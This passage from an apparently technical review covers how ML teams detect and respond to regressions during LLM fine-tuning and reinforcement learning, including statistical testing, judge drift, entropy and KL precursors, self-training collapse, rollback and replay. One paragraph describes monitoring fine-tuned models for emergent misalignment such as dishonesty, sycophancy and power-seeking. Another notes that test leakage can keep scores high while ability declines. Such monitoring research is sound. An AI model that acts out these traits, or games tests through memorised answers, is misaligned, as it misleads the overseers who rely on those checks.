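Lee and colleagues demonstrated the system with 20 issues and 110 tests on four Llama models. Llama 4 Maverick passed all 17 code tests, up from 76.5% for Llama 3.3, but passed only two of the six reasoning tests (33.3%), down from five (83.3%). The drop looks like a hidden regression, but even with three losses and no gains, the one-sided p-value would be 0.125. That is reason to write more reasoning tests, but not to reject the model. Eight surveyed users rated the system's regression tracking 4.13 out of 5, which measures their satisfaction rather than how many regressions they caught.

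### A schedule in layers

Small, frequent checks can detect a lasting drop with fewer questions than large, infrequent ones. In the textbook's table, CUSUM takes about 10 checks to detect a drop of one standard error. With four times as many questions per check, the standard error halves, so the same drop equals two standard errors and takes 4 checks to detect. But those 4 checks use as many questions as 16 small ones. Small checks are the better choice if the team can run enough of them before the release decision.

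Within a round, a team could therefore run a few dozen questions per protected task every few hundred steps and measure perplexity on general text. Early checks should be closer together, because some of the collapses described earlier took only 150 steps. At the end of the round, the team should run the full suite, including a separate test of refusals, and compare the new checkpoint with both the fixed baseline and the previous round.

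When a small check raises an alarm, the team can confirm it with a larger test on fresh questions before anyone stops the training. With 20 healthy tasks and a 5% false-alarm limit, each set of checks will lead to about one confirmation test. If the confirmation test has a 1% limit, 200 checks will produce about 0.1 confirmed false alarms instead of 10. However, a real drop must then show up in both tests. If each test detects it 80% of the time, the pair will detect it 64% of the time, although a lasting drop can still be caught at the next check.

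Li automated a similar idea for a live product. A cheap AI judge scored every answer, and an expensive one scored a sample that grew as evidence of a drop accumulated. This method detected artificial drops in one topic at 21% to 28% of the cost of using the expensive judge on every answer, but it took longer to detect them. For the faintest drops, it did no better than sampling at a fixed rate for a similar cost.

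Human reviewers should also read a random sample of answers each round, because automatic tests only measure what somebody thought to score. If a new fault affects 2% of answers, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one example. For a fault that affects 0.1%, the chance is about 10%, and user complaints are more likely to reveal it.

### When the tests themselves decay

A test can become less useful even if nobody changes it. One cause is saturation, which happens when a model gets nearly every question right. A saturated test can still reveal a collapse, but it may miss a decline that affects only harder problems. The team then needs to add harder questions while keeping some of the easy ones.

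Test questions can also leak into the training data. The model may then remember the answers, and its score can stay high while its ability declines. Lee and colleagues built their system partly because public benchmarks become contaminated this way. When a product learns from user sessions, anyone who pastes a test question into a session may be adding it to the next round's data. Even without a leak, a team that repeatedly uses the same test to choose its training data will gradually fit its choices to those questions. One check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model's lead over its baseline is much smaller on the new questions than on the old ones, the old score is no longer trustworthy.

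Lee and colleagues object that constantly replacing a benchmark makes it hard to measure progress over time. A paired test avoids most of this problem because it only requires both versions of the model to answer the same questions. The team can add questions at any time if it has kept the baseline's weights and can still run that model.

The judge can change too. Many teams have a commercial language model mark the answers, and its provider may update it without notice. If the updated judge is stricter, scores fall even when the product hasn't got worse. Li therefore set aside a fixed set of answers that people had already scored, and had the current judge mark one of them at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these old answers, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge. Li's procedure runs one always-valid test on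 this gap and another on the product. It attributes the change to the judge if the gap test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of steps after the product test does.

Li tested this with two real changes of judge. When one Gemini model replaced another, the procedure identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When new instructions made the judge stricter, the procedure identified the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset, where the change in scores was larger. If the old answers aren't scored often enough for their alarm to arrive in time, the procedure will wrongly attribute a change in the judge to the product.

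If the judge changes and the product gets worse at about the same time, the procedure attributes the change in scores only to the judge, so a real regression could go unnoticed. A team that saves the baseline's answers can check for this by having the new judge score both the old and new answers.

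## Can a model's internal signals give warning before its scores fall?

Every test described so far detects a regression after the scores have started to fall. A precursor is a measurable change that comes before the fall, and its lead time is the interval between the two. A useful precursor must appear before an ordinary test could detect the regression, and it must be rare in runs that don't regress. Few studies check both conditions.

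### What the signals measure

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads those probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

*No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the usual entropy measure for reinforcement learning, which averages the next-token entropy H over every position in the model's own answers. H is zero if the model gives one token all the probability, and e^H is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Reinforcement learning already computes the next-token probabilities, so logging entropy adds almost no computation. A team that can see only a model's text can estimate entropy from repetition in the output, as *No Model Required* (2026) does. In a six-generation fine-tuning experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, this estimate moved in the same direction as the model's own entropy in 30 of 39 topics, but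 the rank correlation was only 0.45.

KL divergence from the starting model measures how far the model's answers have moved. To compute it, the team has to keep the starting model and score the same answers with both versions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) used 100 examples for each estimate.

Representation drift is the change in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, averages the activations over a fixed set of prompts to get one vector z for each generation g, then measures the relative change since the previous generation:

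$$\frac{\lVert z_g-z_{g-1}\rVert^2}{\lVert z_{g-1}\rVert^2}$$

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in the two versions. If X and Y hold the two sets of activations, with one row per input and the average row subtracted, then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

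where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value of 1 means that the pattern hasn't changed. Both measures have blind spots. Subtracting the average removes any shift that all the inputs share, and Palit and colleagues think it was a shared shift that hid the old facts in their experiment. Zhang's average has the opposite weakness, because it misses changes that cancel out across the prompts.

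Activations can also reveal a change in the model's general behaviour. Researchers look for a direction in activation space, sometimes called a persona vector, that corresponds to a trait, and track the model's position along it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. It finds each direction once per model, from the average difference between activations under contrasting instructions. At each checkpoint, the model processes 115 neutral prompts without writing answers, so a check takes little compute. The method is meant to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. A decline in arithmetic might not show up in any of the seven trait measurements.

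*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice, then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into more interpretable features, to find the features whose activity had risen most. Pushing the activations away from such features reduced the resulting misalignment, which is good evidence that they help cause it. But the method needs a model that has already gone wrong, so a team could watch for the same features in later runs but could not find the features behind a fault it had never seen.

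### Entropy and KL divergence also change in healthy runs

*What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning, claims that most failed runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. It calls entropy the most predictive sign and treats a steady slide from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a warning of collapse. It also recommends watching for sudden rises in KL divergence or in the size of the weight updates. However, this lead time is measured against the reward, which can stay high while other abilities decline, so a test of protected tasks might have detected the same problem sooner.

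There is a plausible reason why low entropy does damage. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. For groups of G answers, each with probability p of being right, the expected variance of the scores within a group is

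$$p(1-p)\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

When a model gives eight answers to a question and each has a 2% chance of being correct, the expected reward variance within the group is 0.017, and in about 85% of groups all eight answers are wrong. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a cycle in which low entropy leads to near-identical answers, learning stops and the model deteriorates further. This happened to a Qwen model after too much supervised fine-tuning. A DeepSeek model given the same reinforcement learning kept its reward variance at 0.20 to 0.21 and did not collapse. Entropy before reinforcement learning was an inconsistent predictor across random seeds, so the paper adds a second check during the early steps.

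Entropy also falls when training succeeds. *No Free Lunch* cites a formula by Cui and colleagues, R = −a·e^H + b, in which performance R rises as entropy H falls. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this relation depends heavily on the task and that models can improve without losing entropy. An entropy threshold that works for one task may therefore give false alarms or no warning on another. The paper also found that severe drops in entropy go with poor calibration, where a model's confidence does not match its accuracy.

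The evidence on KL divergence is also mixed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends it for estimating forgetting, but cites the 96% fit that Shenfeld and colleagues found in a tiny image classifier, not their lower figure for language models. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so KL divergence accounted for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting on another. Each of those correlations used only six data points, too few to be conclusive. All these studies compare finished models, so they show how much a model has probably forgotten, but not whether divergence rises before scores fall.

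KL divergence can be misleading, depending on which model it is measured against. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model in repeated rounds and measured each round's divergence from the previous round's model. The end-of-round value fell from 0.310 in round 1 to 0.066 in round 4, when scores on external agent tasks collapsed. Another statistic, called polarization in the paper, jumped from 0.054 to 0.195 in round 3, one round before the collapse. But the reward and the external scores had moved in opposite directions since round 2, so an external test in round 3 might have given the same warning.

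Some representation drift is harmless. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured drift as the cosine distance between activations before and after training. Ordinary fine-tuning produced about 11% drift. About 5% appeared in every condition, and the paper attributes this to learning the task format, which is unrelated to forgetting. In other cases, drift may come too late to give warning, since *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* found that a model's output changed long before its representations deteriorated.

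### Does entropy fall before self-training collapses?

Zhang makes the most direct case for internal warnings. The main experiment trained successive generations of a small Transformer on TinyStories, a dataset of short children's stories, and on text written by the previous generation. The planned share of this synthetic text rose by 25 percentage points per generation, reaching 100% at generation 4. Zhang measured entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts and counted a warning when it fell below half its starting value. If entropy was ambiguous, the warning could instead come from a fall in representation drift, meaning that successive generations had begun to differ less.

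In five runs, the median warning came at generation 4 and the median collapse at generation 6. Zhang reports that the warning came first in all five, but the paper's quartiles contradict this. They place the middle half of the warnings at generations 4 to 6 and the middle half of the collapses at exactly generation 6, so in at least one of the five runs the warning must have come no earlier than the collapse. Generation 4 was also the first with no human text, so a team would have known from its data plan that the risk had risen.

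The lead time depends heavily on the definition of collapse. Zhang counts a collapse only when perplexity on validation text is more than five times its lowest value so far and never recovers. A second experiment, on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), shows how much a model can degrade before that point. The table gives entropy as a percentage of its starting value, followed by perplexity. In the "controlled" run, an algorithm reduced the share of synthetic text as entropy fell.

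| Generation | Uncontrolled | 10% real text | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 30.9 | 100%, 30.9 | 100%, 30.9 |
| 1 | 88%, 25.7 | 62%, 27.8 | 88%, 25.7 |
| 2 | 76%, 23.0 | 49%, 32.9 | 80%, 23.4 |
| 3 | 61%, 25.2 | 49%, 34.0 | 76%, 21.9 |
| 4 | 36%, 50.1 | 51%, 33.8 | 72%, 21.5 |
| 7 | 25%, 130.0 | 57%, 31.9 | 73%, 20.2 |
| 10 | 22%, 208.0 | 64%, 29.7 | 71%, 21.0 |

Zhang concludes from these figures that entropy falls before perplexity rises. Entropy does start to fall first, but in the uncontrolled run it doesn't cross the paper's own 50% threshold until generation 4, when perplexity has already more than doubled from its low of 23.0. The warning looks three generations early because the factor-of-five rule doesn't count a collapse until generation 7. A simple alarm for perplexity 5% above its lowest value would have gone off at generation 3, one generation before the entropy warning.

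A more sensitive entropy threshold doesn't solve the problem. To warn at generation 2, before perplexity started rising, the alarm would have to go off when entropy was still at 76% of its starting value. In the controlled run, entropy fell just below that level at generation 3 and stayed there, but perplexity kept improving until generation 8.

The run with 10% real text crossed Zhang's threshold at generation 2, but its perplexity peaked at 34.0 and then fell. Arguably, the warning was correct and the real text prevented a collapse. Even so, entropy alone did not distinguish this run from the one that collapsed.

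The training setup may also make entropy look like a better predictor than it would be in other setups. In at least the TinyStories runs, Zhang generated text with cautious settings, which speed up the loss of rare cases. An image classification experiment sharpened the model's labels before reusing them, which has a similar effect, and Zhang reports that entropy again fell before accuracy. In loops like these, falling entropy is part of how the model collapses, and it might not precede a regression with a different cause.

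### Repair from different generations

Zhang also tested whether later checkpoints were harder to repair. Zhang took four checkpoints from one uncontrolled TinyStories run and trained each on synthetic text mixed with a little real text. The table gives perplexity after repair, so lower is better.

| Checkpoint | 0.5% real, 400 steps | 2% real, 800 steps | 10% real, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
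| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

With the smallest budget, perplexity ended more than twice as high when recovery started from generation 8 as when it started from generation 4. The largest budget almost removed the difference, but it used about 80 times as much real text, assuming the batch size was the same. Generation 4 recovered better than generation 2 with every budget, so this experiment gives no reason to act before generation 4. The experiment used only one run, and small differences between checkpoints could be noise.

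Zhang's control algorithm, Monitor-Trust-Regulator, multiplies the planned share of synthetic data by the square of the fraction of entropy remaining, with a minimum multiplier of 0.2. If entropy has fallen to 80% of its starting value, the share is 64% of what was planned. On TinyStories, all the runs without the algorithm collapsed, and none of the runs with it did.

The paper's comparisons suggest that the benefit came from using less synthetic text, regardless of the entropy readings. The controlled runs averaged 27% synthetic text and ended with a perplexity of 11.9. A constant share of 27% did slightly better, at 10.9. Applying the algorithm's adjustments in random order gave 11.6, although those results varied more between runs. Zhang objects that a team would not know the right constant share in advance and that monitoring should help when data quality changes. That may be true, but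 a constant share of 50% also prevented collapse, with a perplexity of 13.7, and no reported experiment varied data quality during a run.

### Measuring the variety of the answers

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, look for collapse in what the model writes, so their method also works without access to its weights. The model answers a fixed set of prompts, and a separate, unchanging model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. If v is the embedding of one answer, the measure is

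$$\log\det\Bigl(\sum_i v_i v_i^\top\Bigr)=\sum_{j=1}^{384}\log\lambda_j$$

Each eigenvalue λ shows how strongly the answers extend in one direction of the embedding space. Because the formula adds logarithms, a large proportional loss in a rarely used direction counts as much as the same proportional loss in a common direction. Gu and colleagues also correct for the number of answers. The method needs more than 384 answers, and its random error shrinks with the square root of that number.

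They tested the measure on OPT-125M, a small language model, over 50 generations of training on purely synthetic technical text. It fell by 151 when every generation restarted from the original model, and by 1,537 when each generation continued from the previous one's weights, as in repeated fine-tuning. Spread over 384 directions, these drops mean that the typical eigenvalue shrank to about 67% of its original size in the first case and to less than 2% in the second.

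The paper's tables also show that the measure was unsteady. With weights carried over, it was 656 below its starting value at generation 11 but only 266 below at generation 16. It was 305 below at generation 35 and 1,285 below at generation 36. A team checking at generation 16 could have concluded that the model was recovering. Gu and colleagues do not set an alarm threshold, and they report one series for each setting.

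They also calculate a more cautious measure from a mathematical upper bound, which requires no assumptions about answers outside the sample. This measure did not show the contraction at all. It rose by 1,921 at generation 19 and ended close to where it started. They interpret a gap between the two measures as a sign of early collapse, but the gap was still there at generation 50.

Gu and colleagues report that their main measure fell before repetition became obvious. But they compared it only with two simple counts of repeated phrases and deliberately left out perplexity, so the experiment can't show that the measure gives an earlier warning than an ordinary test.

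### Predicting forgetting before training

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tried to estimate the risk to individual facts before the main training run. For each protected fact, they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer. A fact counts as forgotten once its margin drops below zero.

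The researchers made one reference run, then repeated parts of it with tiny changes to the weights in eight directions and recorded how the margins responded. A first-order model, which assumes that these responses are proportional to the size of the change, predicted the effects of new small changes with a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998 on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Five predictions of forgetting based on this model nevertheless failed. One statistic had a rank correlation of 0.639 with the prediction errors, but only 0.075 on new facts. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one the researchers had checked. A proportional response to tiny changes is weak evidence about the effect of a change that large.

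Su and Zhang therefore calculated an upper limit on the probability of forgetting:

$$U=\exp\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\bigl(V+c(a-R)/3\bigr)}\right)$$

Here, a is the margin's smallest distance from the danger line during the reference run, and R is the amount by which changing responses could move the margin. V is the estimated variance from random training noise, and c is the largest effect of one step. The formula applies only if a is greater than R. In an invented example with a = 1, R = 0.2, V = 0.08 and c = 0.05, the limit is about 3%. If R is 0.4 instead, the limit rises to about 14%, above the researchers' 5% cutoff for calling a fact safe.

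They tested the limit in 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. It classified 24% of the eligible facts as safe, and the models forgot none of these in 34,256 checks. A simpler version that ignored R classified 81% as safe but was wrong about 34 facts, across 14 of the combinations. All 34 had an R at least as large as a, although the models retained most facts of that kind.

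These guarantees apply to short runs of 40 or 80 steps that trained a small set of added weights with stochastic gradient descent, a basic optimiser. With Adam, the responses stopped being proportional after about ten steps. The calculation also excludes facts that the reference run had already forgotten, and at 40 steps it takes as much compute as 38 further runs. Su and Zhang recommend it for updates that a team will repeat many times from the same starting model. For a single update, training once and testing the result takes much less compute.

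### A larger test of rare and difficult cases

Neither Zhang nor Gu and colleagues report how early a good test of rare cases would have detected the same collapse. Such a test could be a strong alternative to internal signals. Suppose that 5% of a 1,000-question test covers rare cases, and the model loses 20 percentage points on them but nothing elsewhere. The overall score falls by 1 point, which is about one standard error if 10% of answers change between right and wrong. A separate test of 200 rare cases might show 50 losses and 10 gains, more than five standard errors from no change. The drop is obvious in the smaller test because unaffected questions don't dilute it.

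Checking internal signals doesn't always take less compute than testing the model. Zhang's entropy check requires a model to process 2,000 prompts. With about the same compute, it could answer 2,000 short multiple-choice questions, and the results would also show which task had got worse. Internal signals save more compute when a test requires long written answers, or when training already produces the signal.

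More frequent tests can also reduce a precursor's advantage. If a team tests every 200 steps, the next test comes an average of 100 steps after a problem begins, which equals the longest lead time in *What Broke & Why*. Testing every 50 steps cuts that average to 25.

A team can get more warning from its existing test questions by recording each answer's margin as well as whether the answer is right. A correct answer whose margin is shrinking may soon become wrong. In Su and Zhang's earlier experiments, the smallest margin in the reference run ranked facts by risk better than the simplified formula in five of six conditions. A team can use this ranking to choose which questions to test more often, though it doesn't give a probability.

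Tests can still miss faults that nobody thought to look for, and a general signal may help catch them. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay (2025) recalls production runs in which output quality suddenly collapsed while the usual training measurements looked normal. The only hint was a shift in attention entropy (how widely the model spreads its attention over the input), which nobody was monitoring. This account is anecdotal and includes no count of false alarms.

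For now, a change in an internal signal is a good reason to run more tests, but by itself it is weak grounds for stopping or rolling back. A team that wants an automatic alarm needs to record the signal in healthy rounds as well as failed ones, then check the threshold on new runs, which can expose failures that earlier data missed. For example, one of Su and Zhang's rules for deciding when to trust the simplified formula had no failures in 41 earlier conditions but failed in 5 of the next 31.

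## Does acting early save more than acting late?

An early warning is useful only if acting on it produces a better model than acting later would. If the team has kept a good checkpoint, delay mainly wastes training. Delay does more harm if the old checkpoint is gone, if nobody can tell which checkpoint was good, or if users already have the bad one.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports the most direct experiments on when to intervene. Lin trained two sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems using REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and each program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The main experiments consisted of ten consecutive rounds of 20 steps each. All the problems came from the same collection, so a switch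 of task could not explain a decline.

In a separate 200-step run, the 7B model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. Lin thinks that training first strengthened skills the model already had, then narrowed the model to brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. The experiments did not track how varied the programs were, so this is an interpretation.

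### Restarting from three checkpoints

To test whether the choice of checkpoint matters, Lin trained three checkpoints from the 200-step run for a new round of 20 steps each.

| Restart from | First score | Last score | Average over the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 63% | 81% | 27% |
| Step 100 | 31% | 77% | 31% |
| Step 150 | 41% | 0% | 24% |

The last scores are weak evidence that a model can still recover at step 100 but not at step 150, because each score is the share of 16 programs that passed on one randomly chosen problem, according to the paper's appendix. A very hard problem at the last step could give a healthy model a score of 0%. The averages over the whole round barely differ, though the restart from step 100 has the highest. The supposedly collapsed checkpoint also started its new round with a higher score than the checkpoint from step 100.

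The paper reports no repeated runs, so each row appears to come from a single run. Testing the three checkpoints on the same few hundred problems would have given a much clearer answer. In Zhang's repair experiment, late checkpoints needed more real text to recover. This is better evidence that delay makes repair harder, though it also comes from only one run.

### Intervening between rounds or within them

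Lin compared three ways to limit the damage. The first is a gate between rounds that compares each round's last score with its highest. If the last score is not much lower, the next round goes ahead as planned. If the drop is moderate, the next round is a shorter trial, and if it is severe, the next round is a trial with the default settings. The next round starts from the checkpoint with the highest score.

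The second method, early stopping, also continues from the highest-scoring checkpoint. It runs each round for three steps more than the previous round took to peak, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20. If one round peaks at step 12, the next lasts 15 steps. The length is set before the round begins, so the method does not respond to a decline during that round.

The third method replaces REINFORCE with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the average for the same problem. The table shows pass@1 after ten rounds, averaged over three to five runs per result.

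| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| Gate between rounds | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with gate | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| GRPO with early stopping | not tested | 17.0% |

Lin attributes the gate's weak result at 7B to the timing of the decline. The paper defines onset as the first score below 30% of the round's peak, which came at step 16.7 of 20 on average. About 78% of the drop from peak to end came in a single step. The gate compared the scores after the round was over, too late to stop the decline.

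This timing result probably comes from an error in the analysis. The average round peaked at 34.3% and ended at 16.6%, about half its peak, and on average only 2.6 of the ten rounds in each chain ended below 30% of their peak. Yet the paper reports an onset for all 47 rounds it analysed, always with zero steps remaining. The chains logged an average of only 16.5 steps per round. The software may have recorded the last logged step as the onset when it found no drop below 30% of the peak.

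Even if the timing were right, a gate could still limit the damage by going back to the peak checkpoint, losing only the training done since then, which is less than one round. Early stopping saves some of that training. It used about 22 GPU-hours per chain, compared with 40 without intervention.

It is less clear that stopping sooner produced a better model, because early stopping also carried the peak checkpoint forward and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A partly random search over learning rates and penalty strengths reached 20.1%, close to early stopping's 22.2%, with three runs of each method.

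### How much of the collapse was noise?

Much of the decline within a round could come from luck in the peak score. Suppose a model's true pass rate stays at 20% throughout training, and each score comes from 16 programs. The highest of 20 scores will average about 40% and the last will average 20%, so the model will seem to have lost half its pass rate.

Lin's GRPO rounds had an average peak of 36.9% and an average last score of 20.4%, so noise alone could produce a drop of that size. Differences in difficulty between problems would add more noise. A sudden one-step drop would also be expected after a lucky peak. Some published scores are not multiples of one sixteenth, so they may be averages over several problems, which would make them less noisy than this example. The 200-step run may show a real collapse, but its step-150 checkpoint still averaged 24% when training restarted.

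After five rounds of training, 7B models trained with the gate scored higher than those trained without it in one evaluation (20.0% against 12.3%) and lower in another (26.8% against 41.5%). The untrained 7B model scored 25.0% in the first evaluation. If the first evaluation's scores are comparable with the ten-round results, returning to the untrained model would have beaten every 7B method in the table.

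The gate's advantage at 3B is also uncertain. Across the five pairs of runs, it changed the final score by +11.1, +10.2, +1.7, +1.7 and −1.6 points. Lin resampled these differences and got a 95% interval of 0.4 to 8.9 points, but resampling so few values often gives an interval that is too narrow. A standard t-interval runs from −2.4 to 11.7, so the gate may have had no effect. At 7B, the paper gives individual results for four of the five gated runs (2.5%, 4.4%, 37.2% and 2.3%), and one good run accounts for most of the average.

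Two of the three runs of GRPO with early stopping beat GRPO alone, by 2.7 and 3.7 points. The third scored 33% to 34% at the end of rounds 8 and 9, then 0% at the end of round 10. Lin treats this as a collapse that neither method could prevent, but it could also be a single faulty measurement.

A gate can do harm if it intervenes too often. In a shorter experiment, with three rounds of 50 steps and five runs per condition, models trained with the gate scored 15.7%, compared with 22.5% without it. Lin attributes the lower score to decisions based on too few earlier rounds. Adjusting the gate's threshold after wrong predictions raised the score to 22.0%. In three runs of each, an earlier version that also cut the learning rate after each alarm scored 12.1%, compared with 24.2% for ordinary training. The differences are uncertain, but the experiments show how false alarms could stop useful training.

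Always continuing from the highest-scoring checkpoint gave very different final results: 0.4% on Python, 18.8% on C++ and 25.9% in a single ten-round Python chain. The 0.4% figure is reported as coming from three runs, but with a spread of exactly zero, so it may reflect a single run or an error. If the scores are noisy, this rule also tends to select a checkpoint that was tested on an easy problem.

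KL penalties, which are meant to keep a model's answers close to those of a reference version during training, did not prevent low scores at the end of a round. Without a penalty, three successive 50-step rounds ended with scores of 6%, 75% and 22%. The scores were 7%, 10% and 8% with a constant penalty, and 0%, 6% and 0% with an increasing one. Lin suggests that the penalty held the model close to the damaged version left by the previous round. A fixed, undamaged reference might work better.

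These results may also be mostly noise. With the increasing penalty, the first round ended at 0% and the second began at 63%, although each round was supposed to start from the previous round's checkpoint. Either the second round began from a different checkpoint, or two measurements of the same model differed by 63 points.

### A clearer measure of the cost of delay

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, studied a self-training system in which one part wrote new problems and another learned to solve them. The solver started as Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and trained for 15 rounds. They tested each checkpoint on the same 500 held-out maths problems, with eight answers per problem.

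| Round | Pass@1 | Problems solved in eight attempts | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

If the team kept only the newest model, stopping one round before the peak would leave it with a model that scored 0.7 points below the peak. The gap would be 4.7 points if the team stopped four rounds after the peak, and 14.1 points if it stopped eleven rounds after. If the team had saved the peak model from round 4, it could return to that model after round 15 and would lose only the compute used for the 11 later rounds.

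The researchers also wanted to know when to stop without a labelled test. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's problems and answers, then measured how well it predicted the next round's data. For round t, they calculated

$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

Here D is the set of problems and answers from a round, and ℓ̄ is the average prediction error per token of a small model trained only on the earlier round's data. If C is close to zero, the small model predicts the new data about as well as the old, so the new round probably contains little new to learn.

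One stopping rule ends training when a metric, C, stays below 10% of its first value for two rounds in a row. In runs of six self-training methods, C fell below that threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by this rule raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within 0.83 points of the best checkpoint. Calculating C for the 8-billion-parameter model added only 2.2% to the compute for each round.

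Wang and colleagues' results don't really support their further claim that stopping slightly late does less harm than stopping too early. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5%, which delays the stop, reduced the score on the maths tests by 0.37 points, and raising it to 20% reduced the score by 0.34 points. Only a much earlier stop, at a threshold of 30%, reduced it noticeably more (1.09 points). Wang and colleagues also put the start of the decline at round 9, six rounds after C reached zero, but the table shows a 4.7-point drop by round 8.

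A team can't assume that a stopping point found on one model will suit another. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) studied reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from the model's own confidence or from agreement among its answers. Scores rose and then fell with every such method it tested. The timing depended on the starting model, and tuning the training settings did not prevent the decline.

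### What each remedy needs

Whether a late warning is still useful depends partly on what the team saved before the regression.

| Remedy | What the team needs to have saved | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | The current checkpoint | A false alarm gives up later gains |
| Roll back | Earlier checkpoints, the training state and test scores | The model loses everything it has learned since |
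| Replay old data | Examples of the abilities at risk | Old examples take up part of the training |
| Average weights | The earlier weights | Recovery varies by task |
| Change the data or reward | A record of what each round used | The team has to train again |

Pausing fine-tuning is usually the safest first response, because the team can resume from the saved checkpoint if a larger test finds no drop in performance.

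Rolling back a training run requires saving more than the weights. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a system that trains a model with one main reward and a series of temporary extra ones. When it drops an extra reward, it returns to the highest-scoring checkpoint from while that reward was active. Each checkpoint includes the weights, the optimiser's state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, a step counter and a test score. The optimiser's state matters because methods such as Adam use a running record of recent updates to choose the next one. The system keeps its record of dropped rewards when it rolls back, because otherwise it would repeat the same phase.

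The checkpoint with the best score isn't always the best one to train further. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model learned from examples and then went through reinforcement learning. The versions that had made 1 and 16 passes through the examples eventually collapsed during reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the 16-pass version had a higher pass@1 than the 8-pass version that the researchers preferred. The paper recommends also looking at answer length and how often the model solves a problem when given several attempts. A team should therefore keep several checkpoints, including some that didn't have the best score at the time.

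A rollback doesn't have to discard the data collected since the old checkpoint. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robot folding competition, repeatedly went back to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and trained it on everything collected since. This seemed to free the robot's control model from habits that continuous training had not changed, but the evidence is four rollbacks with no comparison runs. The approach is riskier when a model trains on its own text, because text from the damaged model can give the restored model the same gaps.

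### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes old training examples into a new round so that the model keeps training on tasks it can already do. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) uses replay in an automated system that repairs small models after they make mistakes in deployment. Between 10% and 20% of the new training data comes from the previous model's training set. The rest is mostly corrected mistakes and similar-looking cases with different answers, which teach the model when a correction does not apply.

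Their system accepts a new version only if it fails no more than two regression-test items that the old version got right. In seven scenarios built from synthetic user logs, the system improved the model or kept its performance steady, while simple retraining lost up to 43 points. The comparison covers the whole system, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from replay. The researchers designed the test themselves and work at Fastino Labs, which built the system.

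A fixed limit of two new failures becomes stricter as the test grows. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter model twice, about 0.64% of all items went from right to wrong. On a test of 1,000 items, that would be about six new failures, so the gate would reject a model that hadn't changed. Atreja and colleagues deliberately chose an absolute limit because even one systematic fault may deserve investigation. It is reasonable to investigate three failures, but they may not justify automatic rejection.

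Replay is harder if the team didn't train the original model. Huang and colleagues point out that many developers of open models have not released their pretraining data, and that adding such data makes training more expensive. Replay after the damage can still work for some behaviours. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, ten examples of refusals restored the safety score.

### Combining old and new weights

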